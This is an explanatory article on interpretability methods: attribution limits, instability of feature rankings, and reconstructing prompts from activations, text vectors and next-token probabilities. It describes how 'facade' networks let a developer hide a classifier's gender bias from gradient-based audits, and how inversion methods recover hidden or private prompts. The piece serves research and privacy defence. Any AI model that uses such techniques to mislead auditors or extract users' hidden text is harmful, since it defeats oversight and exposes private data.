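To calculate how often it detects a real effect, Bilodeau and colleagues assume a limit $L$ on how steeply the output can change. If the shift reaches $\varepsilon$ at some point, it can't return to zero within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side. A random value falls into this stretch with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, so

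$$\mathrm{Sens} = 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each try succeeds with probability 0.4, and five tries detect the effect 92% of the time. (If the largest shift occurs at the edge of the range, only half of the stretch counts and the test needs more tries.)

The number of model calls needed rises quickly when features can change together. With ten features, a random point has a probability of about 0.0001 of falling into the right stretch for all ten. The formula then requires about 22,000 model calls for 90% sensitivity, which the paper rounds to 20,000. With 20 features, it requires about 200 million.

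Many questions about a prompt are narrower, such as whether an applicant's name affects a model's assessment. To test this, someone can substitute 50 other names and compare the 50 target scores with the original. The comparison covers only those names in that prompt, but it shows whether changing the name changes the target score, which the name's attribution score may not show.

### Does the theorem apply to transformers?

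The proof covers continuous inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values. Embedding coordinates are continuous, so the theorem is relevant to integrated gradients on a language model. A user who sees only one total score per token has even less information than the theorem assumes.

A word that is either present or absent has just two values, however. With one such word, a complete score determines everything, because there is only one change to make. The problem returns with two words. Compare the earlier two-word model with an additive one:

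$$F = 2g - 3ng, \qquad G = -1.5n + 0.5g$$

Both models, $F$ and $G$, give "not good" a score of −1. With the empty text as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values assign −1.5 to "not" and +0.5 to "good" in both models. But deleting "good" raises $F$ from −1 to 0 and lowers $G$ from −1 to −1.5. The attribution therefore doesn't determine even whether deleting the word raises or lowers the output.

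It is harder to tell how often this matters in a trained language model. The theorem proves that some models in a class are misleading, but a user has one particular model, and training may make such models rare. The experiments included no transformers and no text. The counterexamples in the proof are additive functions, and Leemann and colleagues showed that transformers can't represent these exactly across texts of all lengths. However, an approximate counterexample would mislead a reader just as well.

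The theorem doesn't cover methods such as plain gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, leave-one-out and AttnLRP, because their scores don't have to sum to the change from the baseline. That doesn't make them reliable in general. A gradient distinguishes A from B, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always detect whether an output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. For larger changes, it can fail badly. Extrapolating from B's slope of −1 at $x = 1$ gives an output of 1.6 at $x = 0.4$, but the actual output is 0.8.

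*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) extends the criticism to some of these methods. It counts an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. By this standard, gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function. This is plausible, because such a function can have a given slope at one point and do almost anything elsewhere. Counterfactual explanations, which give a changed input that would change the prediction, also fail for differentiable functions, and SHAP fails for decision trees. The paper derives conditions under which methods become informative, though these are often stronger than one might expect. The result is compatible with the success of gradients for tiny changes, since the slope at one point can answer a question about that point without narrowing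 down the rest of the function.

### Rankings of interchangeable features

So far the model has been fixed. Developers also retrain models, and two equally accurate versions may rely on different features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, examine what this means for rankings of features by importance. They consider three properties:

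- A faithful ranking places one feature above another whenever the model's importance score for it is higher.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model in the set under consideration.
- A complete ranking orders every pair, without ties. (This has nothing to do with scores that sum to a total.)

They prove that no ranking can have all three properties if two of the models rank some pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose "good" and "great" always occur together in the training reviews, and two training runs produce equally accurate models, one relying mainly on "good" and the other on "great". A single ranking without ties has to put one of the words first, so it is wrong about one of the models.

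Most of the evidence on how often such pairs of models occur comes from tabular data and gradient-boosted trees. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour cells, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Their SHAP order differed between training runs 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. Caraker and colleagues found at least one unstable pair of features in 52 of 77 public datasets, counting a pair as unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time.

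Correlation alone doesn't cause this. In the breast cancer data, another pair of features had a correlation of 0.82 but flipped only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important. A dataset of real loans had no unstable pairs at all, despite correlations of up to 0.86.

Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the importance scores over many trained models and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated. They recommend at least 25 models, which brought flips below 1% on artificial data. For the breast cancer pair, averages of 25 models still flipped 30% of the time. Averages of 50 never flipped, but the experiment used only 50 models, so that may be because every average contained the same ones.

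The evidence for language models is thin. One preprint reports that when DistilBERT was fine-tuned five times on film reviews, 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs had an unstable order, including "not" and "bad". The rankings came from attention weights instead of SHAP values, and the preprint calls the result preliminary. It also describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

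Stability across model versions matters little to someone who asks why one deployed model gave one answer. With fixed weights and a deterministic method, the ranking is reproducible, and it can be faithful to that model even if the next version would rank the words differently. Stability matters more when people draw conclusions about the task, such as "'good' is a better sign of a positive review than 'great'", or when a lender has to give applicants reasons that still hold after the model is updated. In a simulation with 25 credit models, 43% of rejected applicants got a different main reason depending on which model produced it.

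### Gradients that a developer can alter

A developer who wants to mislead an auditor doesn't have to hope for an unlucky model. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, add a small second network to a BERT classifier. They call it a facade model and train it to have large gradients at chosen tokens while giving every class the same probability. The combined model adds up the two outputs:

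$$\tilde f(x) = f_{\text{original}}(x) + g_{\text{facade}}(x)$$

A one-variable example shows why this works. Suppose the original model outputs $x$ and the facade adds $0.01\sin(1000x)$. The facade never changes the output by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −10 and 10, so it dominates the gradient. That gradient is a correct derivative of the combined model, but it describes changes too small to help explain how the model treats real inputs.

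On film-review sentences, the combined model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues recorded how often the first token of the text received the highest attribution score, after training the facade to put it there:

| Method | Original model | With facade | With facade and retrained original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (absolute value) | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
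| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

Integrated gradients resisted the basic attack because they average the slope over a long path, where the facade's upward and downward swings largely cancel. For the last column, the researchers also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, which made the attack on integrated gradients much more effective. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same extra training raised the figure for integrated gradients only to 5.6%.

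They also built a deliberately biased classifier that decides whether a biography describes a surgeon or a physician. Its training data contained few female surgeons and few male physicians, so it learned to rely on gender. Before the attack, pronouns such as "he" and "her" had gradient scores 15% above those of the average token. Afterwards their scores were 56% below average, although the predictions barely changed. An auditor who looked only at gradients could conclude that gender hardly mattered. Integrated gradients still gave the pronouns scores well above average.

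Inspecting the weights may not reveal the facade, because the developer can merge the two networks layer by layer, shuffle the rows and columns, and add a little noise. Wang and colleagues didn't test this concealment in depth. An auditor could fine-tune the model to try to remove the facade, but that changes the model being examined. If the explanation then looks different, the auditor can't tell whether the developer had tampered with the model or the fine-tuning caused the difference.

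LIME and SHAP don't use gradients, so this attack doesn't affect them, but other researchers have found ways to fool them. It was unclear in 2020 whether one model could fool every method at once, and Wang and colleagues advise auditors to use several methods, as different as possible. Tests on ordinary text are probably the hardest to fool. If an auditor swaps the pronouns in a large set of realistic biographies, a biased model can pass only by giving the same predictions for both versions, and then it no longer shows the bias on those texts.

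## How can an input be reconstructed from a model's activations?

The most direct way to reconstruct the original input from a given activation is to guess an input, compute its activation, and keep changing the guess until the two activations match.

### Matching an activation by gradient descent

For images, Mahendran and Vedaldi search for the input $x$ that minimises

$$\lVert h(x) - h^* \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

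where $h^*$ is the given activation. The first term measures how far the current image's activation is from the target. The second penalises images that don't look natural, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient of this sum with respect to the pixels.

Networks discard some fine detail, so an image full of noise can have almost the same activation as a clean photograph. The penalty steers the search away from such images. One version adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Four pixels in a row with brightness 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 have a single jump of 0.6, so the penalty is 0.36. If the values alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, there are three jumps and the penalty is 1.08. A reconstruction may therefore look smooth because of the penalty rather than the activation.

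Tokens don't allow small changes like these, and there are far too many texts to try them all. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion possible texts of two tokens and $10^{47}$ of ten.

One way around this is to search among embeddings, which are continuous. *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* (Badger, 2024) runs gradient descent on the embeddings and converts the result to tokens at the end. But the search can stop at a point that isn't the embedding of any token. Suppose the embedding of "report" is $(1, 0)$ and that of "reports" is $(0.8, 0.2)$. If the true token is "report" but the search stops at $(0.87, 0.12)$, the nearest token is "reports", so the reconstructed word is plural instead of singular.

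Badger's method recovered little or nothing of the input from the last layer of small transformers trained on children's stories. It did much better with "masked mixers", networks that replace attention with learned weights that don't depend on the text. Badger concludes that attention loses most of the information in the input. However, the last layer might still contain the information, and gradient descent might fail to find it.

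### Training a second model to do the inversion

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a network to turn image activations back into images. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, a trained inverter for text. It reconstructs a passage from the output of an embedding model, which turns the whole passage into one vector so that a search engine can find passages with a similar meaning. We will call this vector a text vector, to distinguish it from the embedding of a single token.

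Vec2text doesn't need the embedding model's weights or gradients. It only needs to send texts to the model and receive vectors back. It works as follows:

1. A language model, trained on millions of passages and their vectors, writes a first guess from the target vector.
2. The embedding model computes the vector of this guess.
3. A second language model, the corrector, receives the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the guess itself. It writes a new guess.
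4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times in the tests.

On 32-token passages from Wikipedia, vec2text's first guess was never exactly right. After 50 corrections, it recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly. This rose to 92% when it also kept several candidate texts at each step and continued with those whose vectors were closest to the target.

Longer passages were much harder to recover. With an embedding model from OpenAI, vec2text recovered 60.9% of passages of up to 32 tokens, but only 8% in a set that averaged 81 tokens. The vectors of the reconstructions in the second set still had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the targets, where 1 means the same direction, so a very close vector doesn't guarantee the right text. In a set of clinical notes with invented names, vec2text recovered 89% of full names. In one note, it changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson" but recovered most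 of the sentence.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated these experiments and got similar results on texts like the training data. On the Wikipedia passages, the BLEU score after one correction was 49.4, compared with 50.7 in the original experiments. BLEU measures overlapping word sequences on a scale up to 100.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text on newer commercial embedding models, using inputs of 60 to 80 characters, making at most five corrections, and keeping only one candidate at a time. From the vectors of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, vec2text recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones, ignoring capitalization. The texts and settings differ from those used for the earlier 92% result, so these figures don't show that newer models are safer.

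Elaasar and Lopes suggest that common phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health-related instructions easier to reconstruct. A trained inverter can fill gaps with likely wording, so part of a reconstruction may come from language patterns the inverter learned in training, just as smoothness in a reconstructed image can come from the penalty.

### Can two prompts have the same activation?

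Even a perfect match between activations proves little if another text would match equally well. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this almost never happens in decoder-only transformers. Write $r_\theta(s)$ for the last-token activation that a model with weights $\theta$ computes on prompt $s$. Suppose we draw the initial weights at random from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution, and then train the model by gradient descent for any finite number of steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability 1, the trained model satisfies

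$$s \neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r_\theta(s) \neq r_\theta(s')$$

for all prompts up to the maximum length. In other words, the map from prompts to last-token activations is injective.

The proof starts with two fixed prompts and treats the distance between their activations as a function of the weights:

$$c(\theta) = \lVert r_\theta(s) - r_\theta(s') \rVert^2$$

The prompts collide when $c(\theta) = 0$. Every operation in the network, such as a matrix product or a softmax, is real-analytic, which means that a power series gives its exact value near any point, so $c$ is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume.

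For example, suppose a model has two weights, and one prompt produces the activation $\theta_1^2$ while another produces $\theta_2$. The activations are equal only when the weights lie on the parabola $\theta_2 = \theta_1^2$. A parabola has no area, so a randomly drawn pair of weights lies on it with probability zero.

We still have to show that $c$ isn't zero everywhere, and one choice of weights where it is nonzero is enough. Take "A report about the Impressionists" and "A study about the Impressionists", which differ in the second token. We can choose weights that make one attention head at the last position attend almost entirely to the second token, and that give "report" and "study" different value vectors. The last-token activations then differ. If two prompts differ in the last token, we can switch off the other updates and give the two tokens different embeddings. There are only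 finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so the probability that any pair collides is still zero.

Training could in principle undo this by moving the weights to a point where prompts collide. A step of gradient descent replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size. If $L = \theta^2/2$ and $\eta = 1$, every starting value lands on 0. With $\eta = 0.5$, the step halves every value, so an interval shrinks but doesn't collapse to a point. Nikolaou and colleagues show that for transformers, a step can stretch or bend the space of weights but can't reduce a region with volume to zero volume, except near a set of starting points that has measure zero. The weights therefore still have a probability density after each step, and the probability of a collision stays zero.

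The theorem has exceptions. Someone can deliberately create collisions by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding. The theorem also requires the nonlinear function in the feed-forward blocks to be real-analytic, which includes the widely used GELU but excludes ReLU because of its sharp corner at zero. Nikolaou and colleagues state the result for gradient descent on the full data or on small batches, but developers usually train large models with Adam, which uses a different update rule.

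The proof also assumes exact real numbers, while computers round them. An activation in GPT-2 small consists of 768 numbers. If each has 16 bits, there are at most $2^{12288}$ different activations, which is fewer than the number of possible prompts with 787 tokens. Some of these prompts must therefore share an activation, though nearly all of them are meaningless strings of tokens.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and code, and compared the last-token activations of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They counted a distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none. The smallest distances in four of the models were:

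| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives different last-layer values for three of these models at full precision, but they are also far above the threshold.)

Random prompts are rarely very similar, so the researchers ran a harder test. They took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and compared the activations of the resulting prompts. Again they found no collisions, among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

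These results count against Badger's conclusion that attention loses most of the input.

### SipIt: testing one token at a time

Injectivity guarantees that only one input could have produced a given set of activations, but finding that input could still be slow. Nikolaou and colleagues propose an algorithm called SipIt, which uses the fact that the activation at each position depends only on the token there and those before it.

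Suppose the vocabulary contains only "not", "good" and "bad", and someone has the activations $(1.0, 0.2)$ and $(-0.2, 0.6)$ from the two positions of an unknown text. SipIt first runs the model on each possible first token and compares the results with the first activation. It then keeps the matching token and tries each possible second token after it. With invented activations, the search might look like this:

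| Position | Candidate text | Activation | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "not" | (1.0, 0.2) | yes |
| 1 | "good" | (0.3, 0.9) | no |
| 1 | "bad" | (−0.4, 0.8) | no |
| 2 | "not not" | (0.9, 0.5) | no |
| 2 | "not good" | (−0.2, 0.6) | yes |
| 2 | "not bad" | (0.4, 0.7) | no |

The text is "not good". SipIt needs at most 3 + 3 = 6 tests here, while there are 3 · 3 = 9 possible texts. The gap grows quickly with length. For a 20-token text in GPT-2's vocabulary, SipIt needs at most about a million tests, but there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts.

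SipIt needs the model's weights and the activation at every position in one layer. Without the first activation in the example, we couldn't confirm "not" before trying the second token, so we would have to test whole texts. By the theorem, the last activation alone almost surely identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

The activations don't have to be exact. SipIt still finds the right token if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between any two candidates there. At the second position in the example, the closest candidates, "not not" and "not bad", are about 0.54 apart, so SipIt finds the right token with any error below about 0.27.

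To save time, SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to test first. Nikolaou and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, and 10% of the prompts were random strings. It recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Testing tokens in random order also recovered every token but took 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts, an older method that uses gradients to find approximate prompts, took even longer and recovered none. SipIt also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, after testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

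### When the search picks the wrong token

SipIt alternates between a continuous search and tests of real tokens, while Słowikowski and Majewski do one after the other. They also start from GPT-2 small's weights and its last-layer activations at every position. For each position, they optimise a free vector in the embedding space until the model's activation is close to the target, then test the nearest real tokens and commit to one.

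With up to 1,000 optimisation steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, the method recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. Testing candidates accounts for much of the higher figure, since 10,000 tokens are about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary. On the same 100 texts, SipIt recovered 100% at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more accurate version of the optimisation method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

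The slower method failed most often on "the", the comma, "and" and "of". The embeddings of such common tokens lie close together, so a small error leads the method to pick a neighbouring token. The embeddings of names, technical terms and digits lie farther from their neighbours, and the method recovered these tokens much more reliably.

It can also detect its own mistakes without the original text. After choosing a token, it runs the model on that token and compares the activation with the target. If every token is right, the accumulated error stays around $10^{-11}$. A wrong token raises the error sharply, and it keeps growing because later activations depend on that token. By the end of the text, the error is about ten orders of magnitude larger for an incorrect reconstruction than for a correct one.

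### Starting from output probabilities

Activations normally stay inside the provider's system, but some services return the probabilities of possible next tokens. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from a single list of these probabilities covering the whole vocabulary. Later work calls this method Logit2Text. For Llama 2 7B, it recovered 27% of the prompts exactly, without access to Llama's weights or activations.

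A model's prediction of one token reveals a lot about the text before it. The researchers replaced a word in Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the model's predictions at later positions with and without the change. The effect on the probabilities of the most likely tokens faded with distance from the replaced word, but many small differences remained among unlikely tokens.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) connects next-token probabilities to activations. In the earlier example, "has", "have" and "was" had logits of 3, 1 and 0. The probabilities aren't enough to calculate these logits, but they are enough to calculate the differences between them: the logarithm of P("has")/P("was") is exactly 3, and that of P("have")/P("was") is exactly 1. Because the logits are the final activation multiplied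 by a fixed matrix, $D + 1$ probabilities are normally enough to recover an activation of $D$ numbers, up to a fixed linear transformation. Together with the injectivity theorem, this means that exact next-token probabilities normally identify the whole prompt in principle.

A service that returns no probabilities can still leak them if users can add a bias to a chosen token's logit. Suppose the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. If the output changes from "has" to "have" once the user adds more than 2 to the logit of "have", that logit was originally 2 below the logit of "has". Repeating this for other tokens gives their probabilities but takes many requests.

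PILS, Nazir and colleagues' method, collects such recovered activations over several generation steps and passes them to a trained inverter. Later steps help because some parts of the prompt affect the answer only after a few words. With 64 steps, PILS recovered 51% of Llama 2 Chat prompts exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On prompts about code, which differed from the training data, it recovered 60%, compared with 17%. For the more recent Llama 3 Instruct, it recovered at most 33% of the first set of prompts.

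Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, search for the prompt instead of training an inverter. Their algorithm, SODA, needs the model's weights and the prompt's length, but no activations. It replaces the token at each position with a weighted mixture of all tokens in the vocabulary, then adjusts the mixture's weights by gradient descent until the model's output probabilities match the observed ones.

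The mixture weights come from a softmax over one adjustable number per token, divided by a small constant called the temperature. With three tokens and the numbers 0.2, 0.1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. SODA's usual temperature of 0.05 gives about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which puts most of the weight on one token. At every step, the algorithm also tests the text formed by the tokens with the largest weights and stops if the model's output for that text matches the target.

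Skapars and colleagues tested SODA mostly on TinyStories-33M, a very small model, using random strings of one to ten tokens and a single list of logits. SODA recovered 79.5% of the strings exactly, compared with 19.7% for the next best method. Its success rate fell from 100% for three tokens to 13.6% for ten, and the ten-token rate on GPT-2 small was only 0.2%. Unlike SipIt, SODA can't confirm the first token before looking for the second, so it has to find all the tokens together. Ordinary text was easier to recover than random strings, and SODA recovered 95.7% of inputs of up to ten tokens from children's stories.

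Recovering a prompt depends heavily on how much information the output contains. With only 25 generated tokens and no logits, SODA recovered 3.6% of the random strings. Different prompts can easily lead to the same words, even if they give those words different probabilities. *PTP* (2026), which also works from the response text alone, therefore defines inversion as finding any prompt that leads to the response. It trains a model to predict previous tokens, so the model reads the response backwards and then writes a prompt from its last token to its first.

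The results so far come from different models and texts, so the percentages below don't rank the methods. They do show what each method needs:

| Method | Access to the model | Starting point | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SipIt | Weights | Activations at every position of one layer | 100% (20 tokens, GPT-2 small) |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | Weights | Last-layer activations at every position | 97.5% (10 tokens, GPT-2 small) |
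| Vec2text | Queries | One text vector | 92% (32 tokens), 8% (about 81 tokens) |
| Logit2Text | Queries | Next-token probabilities, one step | 27% (Llama 2 7B) |
| PILS | Queries | Next-token probabilities, up to 64 steps | 51% (Llama 2 Chat) |
| SODA | Weights and prompt length | Logits, one step | 79.5% (1 to 10 random tokens, TinyStories-33M) |
| SODA, text only | Weights and prompt length | 25 generated tokens | 3.6% (same strings) |

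### Activations as private data

Reconstruction can expose private text in systems that share activations or text vectors instead of the words. Some systems run the first layers of a model on a user's device and send only the activations to a server. Others store text vectors in a database run by an outside company. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits activations is in effect handling the user's text, and that the same data-protection duties should apply. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues also recommend treating text vectors like raw data, although they found that adding a little random noise made the vectors much harder to invert without much harm to search.

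The risk depends on what an attacker can access. Activations from every position of an open-weight model reveal nearly as much as the prompt itself, while a response without logits reveals much less. Partial recovery can also do harm, because reconstructions in Słowikowski and Majewski's experiments were more likely to get "the" wrong than a name or a number.

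## What does a reconstruction explain about a prediction?

An exact reconstruction contains every token of the prompt, including tokens that didn't affect the answer. SipIt recovered even random strings perfectly, so a word's appearance in the reconstruction doesn't show that the model used it. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last-token activation almost surely identifies the whole prompt. A perfect inverter would therefore return the same prompt from every layer, and anyone who ran the model already has that prompt.

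A made-up example shows what is missing. Suppose that at the last position of "A report about the Impressionists" the model computes the activation $h = (s, t, 0.001c)$. The value $s$ is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, $t$ is 1 if the text is about art and −1 if not, and $c$ is a number that identifies the noun, such as 12 for "report" and 40 for "study". The logit of "has" minus the logit of "have" is $2s$.

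| Information | Present in $h$ | Easy to read | Used to choose "has" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which noun is the subject | yes | no | no |
| Topic | yes | yes | no |
| Singular or plural subject | yes | yes | yes |

Exact inversion recovers all three pieces of information. The noun is hard to read because changing "report" to "study" moves $h$ by only 0.028, which would have little effect on a later layer unless that layer had very large weights. The topic is easy to read, but it has no effect on the verb. As Shu (2026) says in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, being able to decode information does not establish that the model uses it.

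### Sampling inputs with similar activations

*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) examines the whole preimage set instead of a single reconstruction. The activation encodes what the members of this set share and has largely lost what varies among them. With a threshold of 0.5, the preimage set of $h$ includes "A study about the Impressionists" but not "Reports about the Impressionists" or "A report about the weather", which are both at a distance of 2. The noun varies within the set, while the topic and the subject's number stay fixed. Sampling thus separates the noun from the topic and number, but it can't show that the model uses the number and ignores the topic.

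An arithmetic example shows more clearly what the samples can reveal. Suppose the activations closest to that of 47 + 35 come from inputs with the tens digits (4, 3), (5, 2) and (6, 1), and that inputs with other tens sums are far away. The activation then distinguishes a tens sum of 7 from other sums, but not the digit pairs that produce it. An exact inverter would return 47 + 35, which would not show this.

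Listing every possible input is rarely feasible, so InversionView trains a generator:

1. Run the model on many inputs and save its activations.
2. Train a second language model, the decoder, to write the input that belongs to an activation.
3. Give the decoder the activation of interest and sample many inputs. Add random noise to the activation, or sample at a higher temperature, to make the inputs more varied.
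4. Run the original model on each sample and measure how far its activation is from the target.

The extra variation is necessary because training rewards the decoder for recovering the original input exactly. The last step removes wrong guesses, but it can't recover inputs that the decoder never generates. If the decoder left out (6, 1) and (5, 2), we would wrongly conclude that the activation encodes the digits 4 and 3. Huang and colleagues checked for such gaps in a model that adds three-digit numbers, where all 810,000 inputs can be enumerated. For eight activations, they calculated the decoder's probability of generating each input, and no input within the threshold had an unusually low probability. With ordinary text, one instead has to write inputs that contradict the hypothesis and check that their activations are far from the original activation.

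### What the samples showed

One of Huang and colleagues' small transformers counts letters. Given "vzzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 7, because "v" occurs seven times before the bar. In another input, the letter to count was "g", which occurred three times. Before the first layer's feed-forward block, the activation at the "g" after the bar was close to the activations for inputs with three or four g's. After the block, only inputs with three were within the threshold. In the second layer, the attention output at the colon still reflected the count, but the samples now contained other letters in place of "g". The model had largely dropped the letter's identity, which was no longer needed to produce the answer.

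The addition model has two layers with four attention heads each, and it gets 98% of test problems right. To predict the first digit of the answer, three heads in the first layer collect the hundreds digits, and the fourth collects the tens digits. After the model adds their outputs, the samples share the hundreds digits and whether the tens digits produce a carry. The samples also helped explain the model's mistakes. In 257 + 145, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on a carry from the ones. The model doesn't consistently pass this carry on, and Huang and colleagues report that this accounts for all its errors.

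Unlike in the illustration, the model did not generally store digits as sums. In one example with the digits 2 and 5, other pairs that add up to 7 had clearly different activations. Huang and colleagues found activations that encoded the sum alone only when the tens digits added up to 9. In that case, the samples included 7 + 2, 6 + 3, 1 + 8 and 5 + 4. They suspect that the model treats these pairs alike because a carry from the ones can reach the hundreds only when the tens digits add up to 9.

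Huang and colleagues also applied InversionView to the 26 attention heads that help GPT-2 small complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out each head's role with specially designed experiments, and InversionView led to a different reading for only three heads. This agreement is good evidence that the samples are informative, although the decoder had to learn only one type of sentence. The InversionView results for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, are preliminary and cover only a few heads involved in recalling facts.

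### How the distance and threshold change the answer

A very small threshold returns only the original input, or inputs that the model can't tell apart at that position. A very large one returns unrelated inputs. The addition model shows what happens in between. For 550 + 737, Huang and colleagues list samples at increasing distances from the output of one head:

| Threshold | Examples of inputs within it | What they have in common |
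|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 539 + 709, 560 + 794 | The first number starts with 5 and the second with 7. |
| 0.05 | also 710 + 571 | One number starts with 5 and the other with 7. |
| 0.15 | also 570 + 691, 805 + 507 | At least one number starts with 5. |

Huang and colleagues argue that these readings differ only in detail, which is true here. But a small threshold can also make meaningless differences look important. At the plus sign in 982 + 347, the nearest samples all had a first number starting with 98, so the activation seemed to encode those two digits. Yet the largest distance between the activations of any two inputs at this position was only 0.0184, so with the usual threshold of 0.1, the preimage set contains every possible input. Replacing the activation with its average over the test set hardly changed the model's predictions.

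They recommend looking at samples over a range of distances before choosing a threshold, then testing the resulting hypothesis experimentally. This is sensible, but a researcher could still choose the threshold that gives the neatest explanation. Reporting results for several thresholds would make that easier to spot.

The choice of distance matters as well. For the counting and addition models, Huang and colleagues divide the ordinary distance by the length of the target activation. For GPT-2 small they use the cosine distance, which depends only on direction:

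$$D_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\lVert h(x) - h^* \rVert}{\lVert h^* \rVert}, \qquad D_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{h(x) \cdot h^*}{\lVert h(x) \rVert\, \lVert h^* \rVert}$$

If the target is $(1, 0)$ and another input gives $(2, 0)$, the normalised distance is 1 and the cosine distance is 0. If a model encoded a count in the length of the vector, the cosine distance would not reflect differences in that count. *Readout Representation* (2025) combines the two kinds of distance for language models by minimising the squared distance minus the cosine similarity.

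All these measures weight every direction in the activation space equally, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may not be ideal, since later layers can be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. Suppose that in the three-number example the logit difference were $2s + 100 \cdot 0.001c$ instead of $2s$. Changing "report" to "study" would then raise it by 2.8, but the preimage set would still include both nouns, because it depends only on how the model computes $h$, not on how later layers use it. The samples can therefore leave out information that the model uses, as well as include information that it doesn't use.

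### Larger models and a measure of what samples share

Reading samples by eye is slow and subjective. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) turns it into a measurement. It gives every input a weight that falls with the distance $d$ between the input's activation and the target activation, for example $\exp(-d^2/\varepsilon^2)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an input at distance 0.05 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 0.2 has a weight of 0.02. A generator then samples inputs roughly in proportion to their weights.

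To test a hypothesis, the researcher writes a function $f$ that returns the property in question, such as the sum of the tens digits. The feature consistency rate is the probability that a sampled input $x$ has the same property as the original input $\hat x$:

$$\mathrm{FCR}(f) = \Pr\big[f(x) = f(\hat x)\big]$$

averaged over many original inputs. For 47 + 35, suppose four samples have the tens digits (4, 3), (5, 2), (6, 1) and (4, 3). The rate is 1 for the sum of the tens digits but 0.5 for the first tens digit. One has to compare these values with chance. A rate of 0.5 is high for a property with ten equally common values, but it means nothing for one with two.

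The generator is always a copy of GPT-2 small, regardless of which model it is used to explain. Luo and colleagues first train it to write inputs of the right kind, such as sentences about people giving each other drinks. They then freeze it and train "control layers", which add information from the target activation to the generator's activations at every step. Noise in the training activations keeps the generator from memorising one input for each. A separate linear map for each place the activations come from lets one generator handle many layers and heads.

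They compared this generator with InversionView's on the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. On average, 3.5% of its samples fell outside the threshold, down from 10.2% with InversionView's. For the worst head, the share fell from 60.5% to 31.7%. The consistency rates also fit earlier findings about this model. The name of the person who receives the drink was most consistent in heads of layers 9 to 11, including those known to copy that name to the output, while the giver's name was most consistent in earlier heads.

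The 2025 version of *InverseScope* covered models with up to 7 billion parameters. According to its abstract, the July 2026 version extends the method to models with 14 billion parameters and to inputs unlike those in the generator's training data. It also reports linear analogies between whole sentences, in which adding the difference between two sentences' activations to a third sentence's activation gives a result close to the activation of a fourth.

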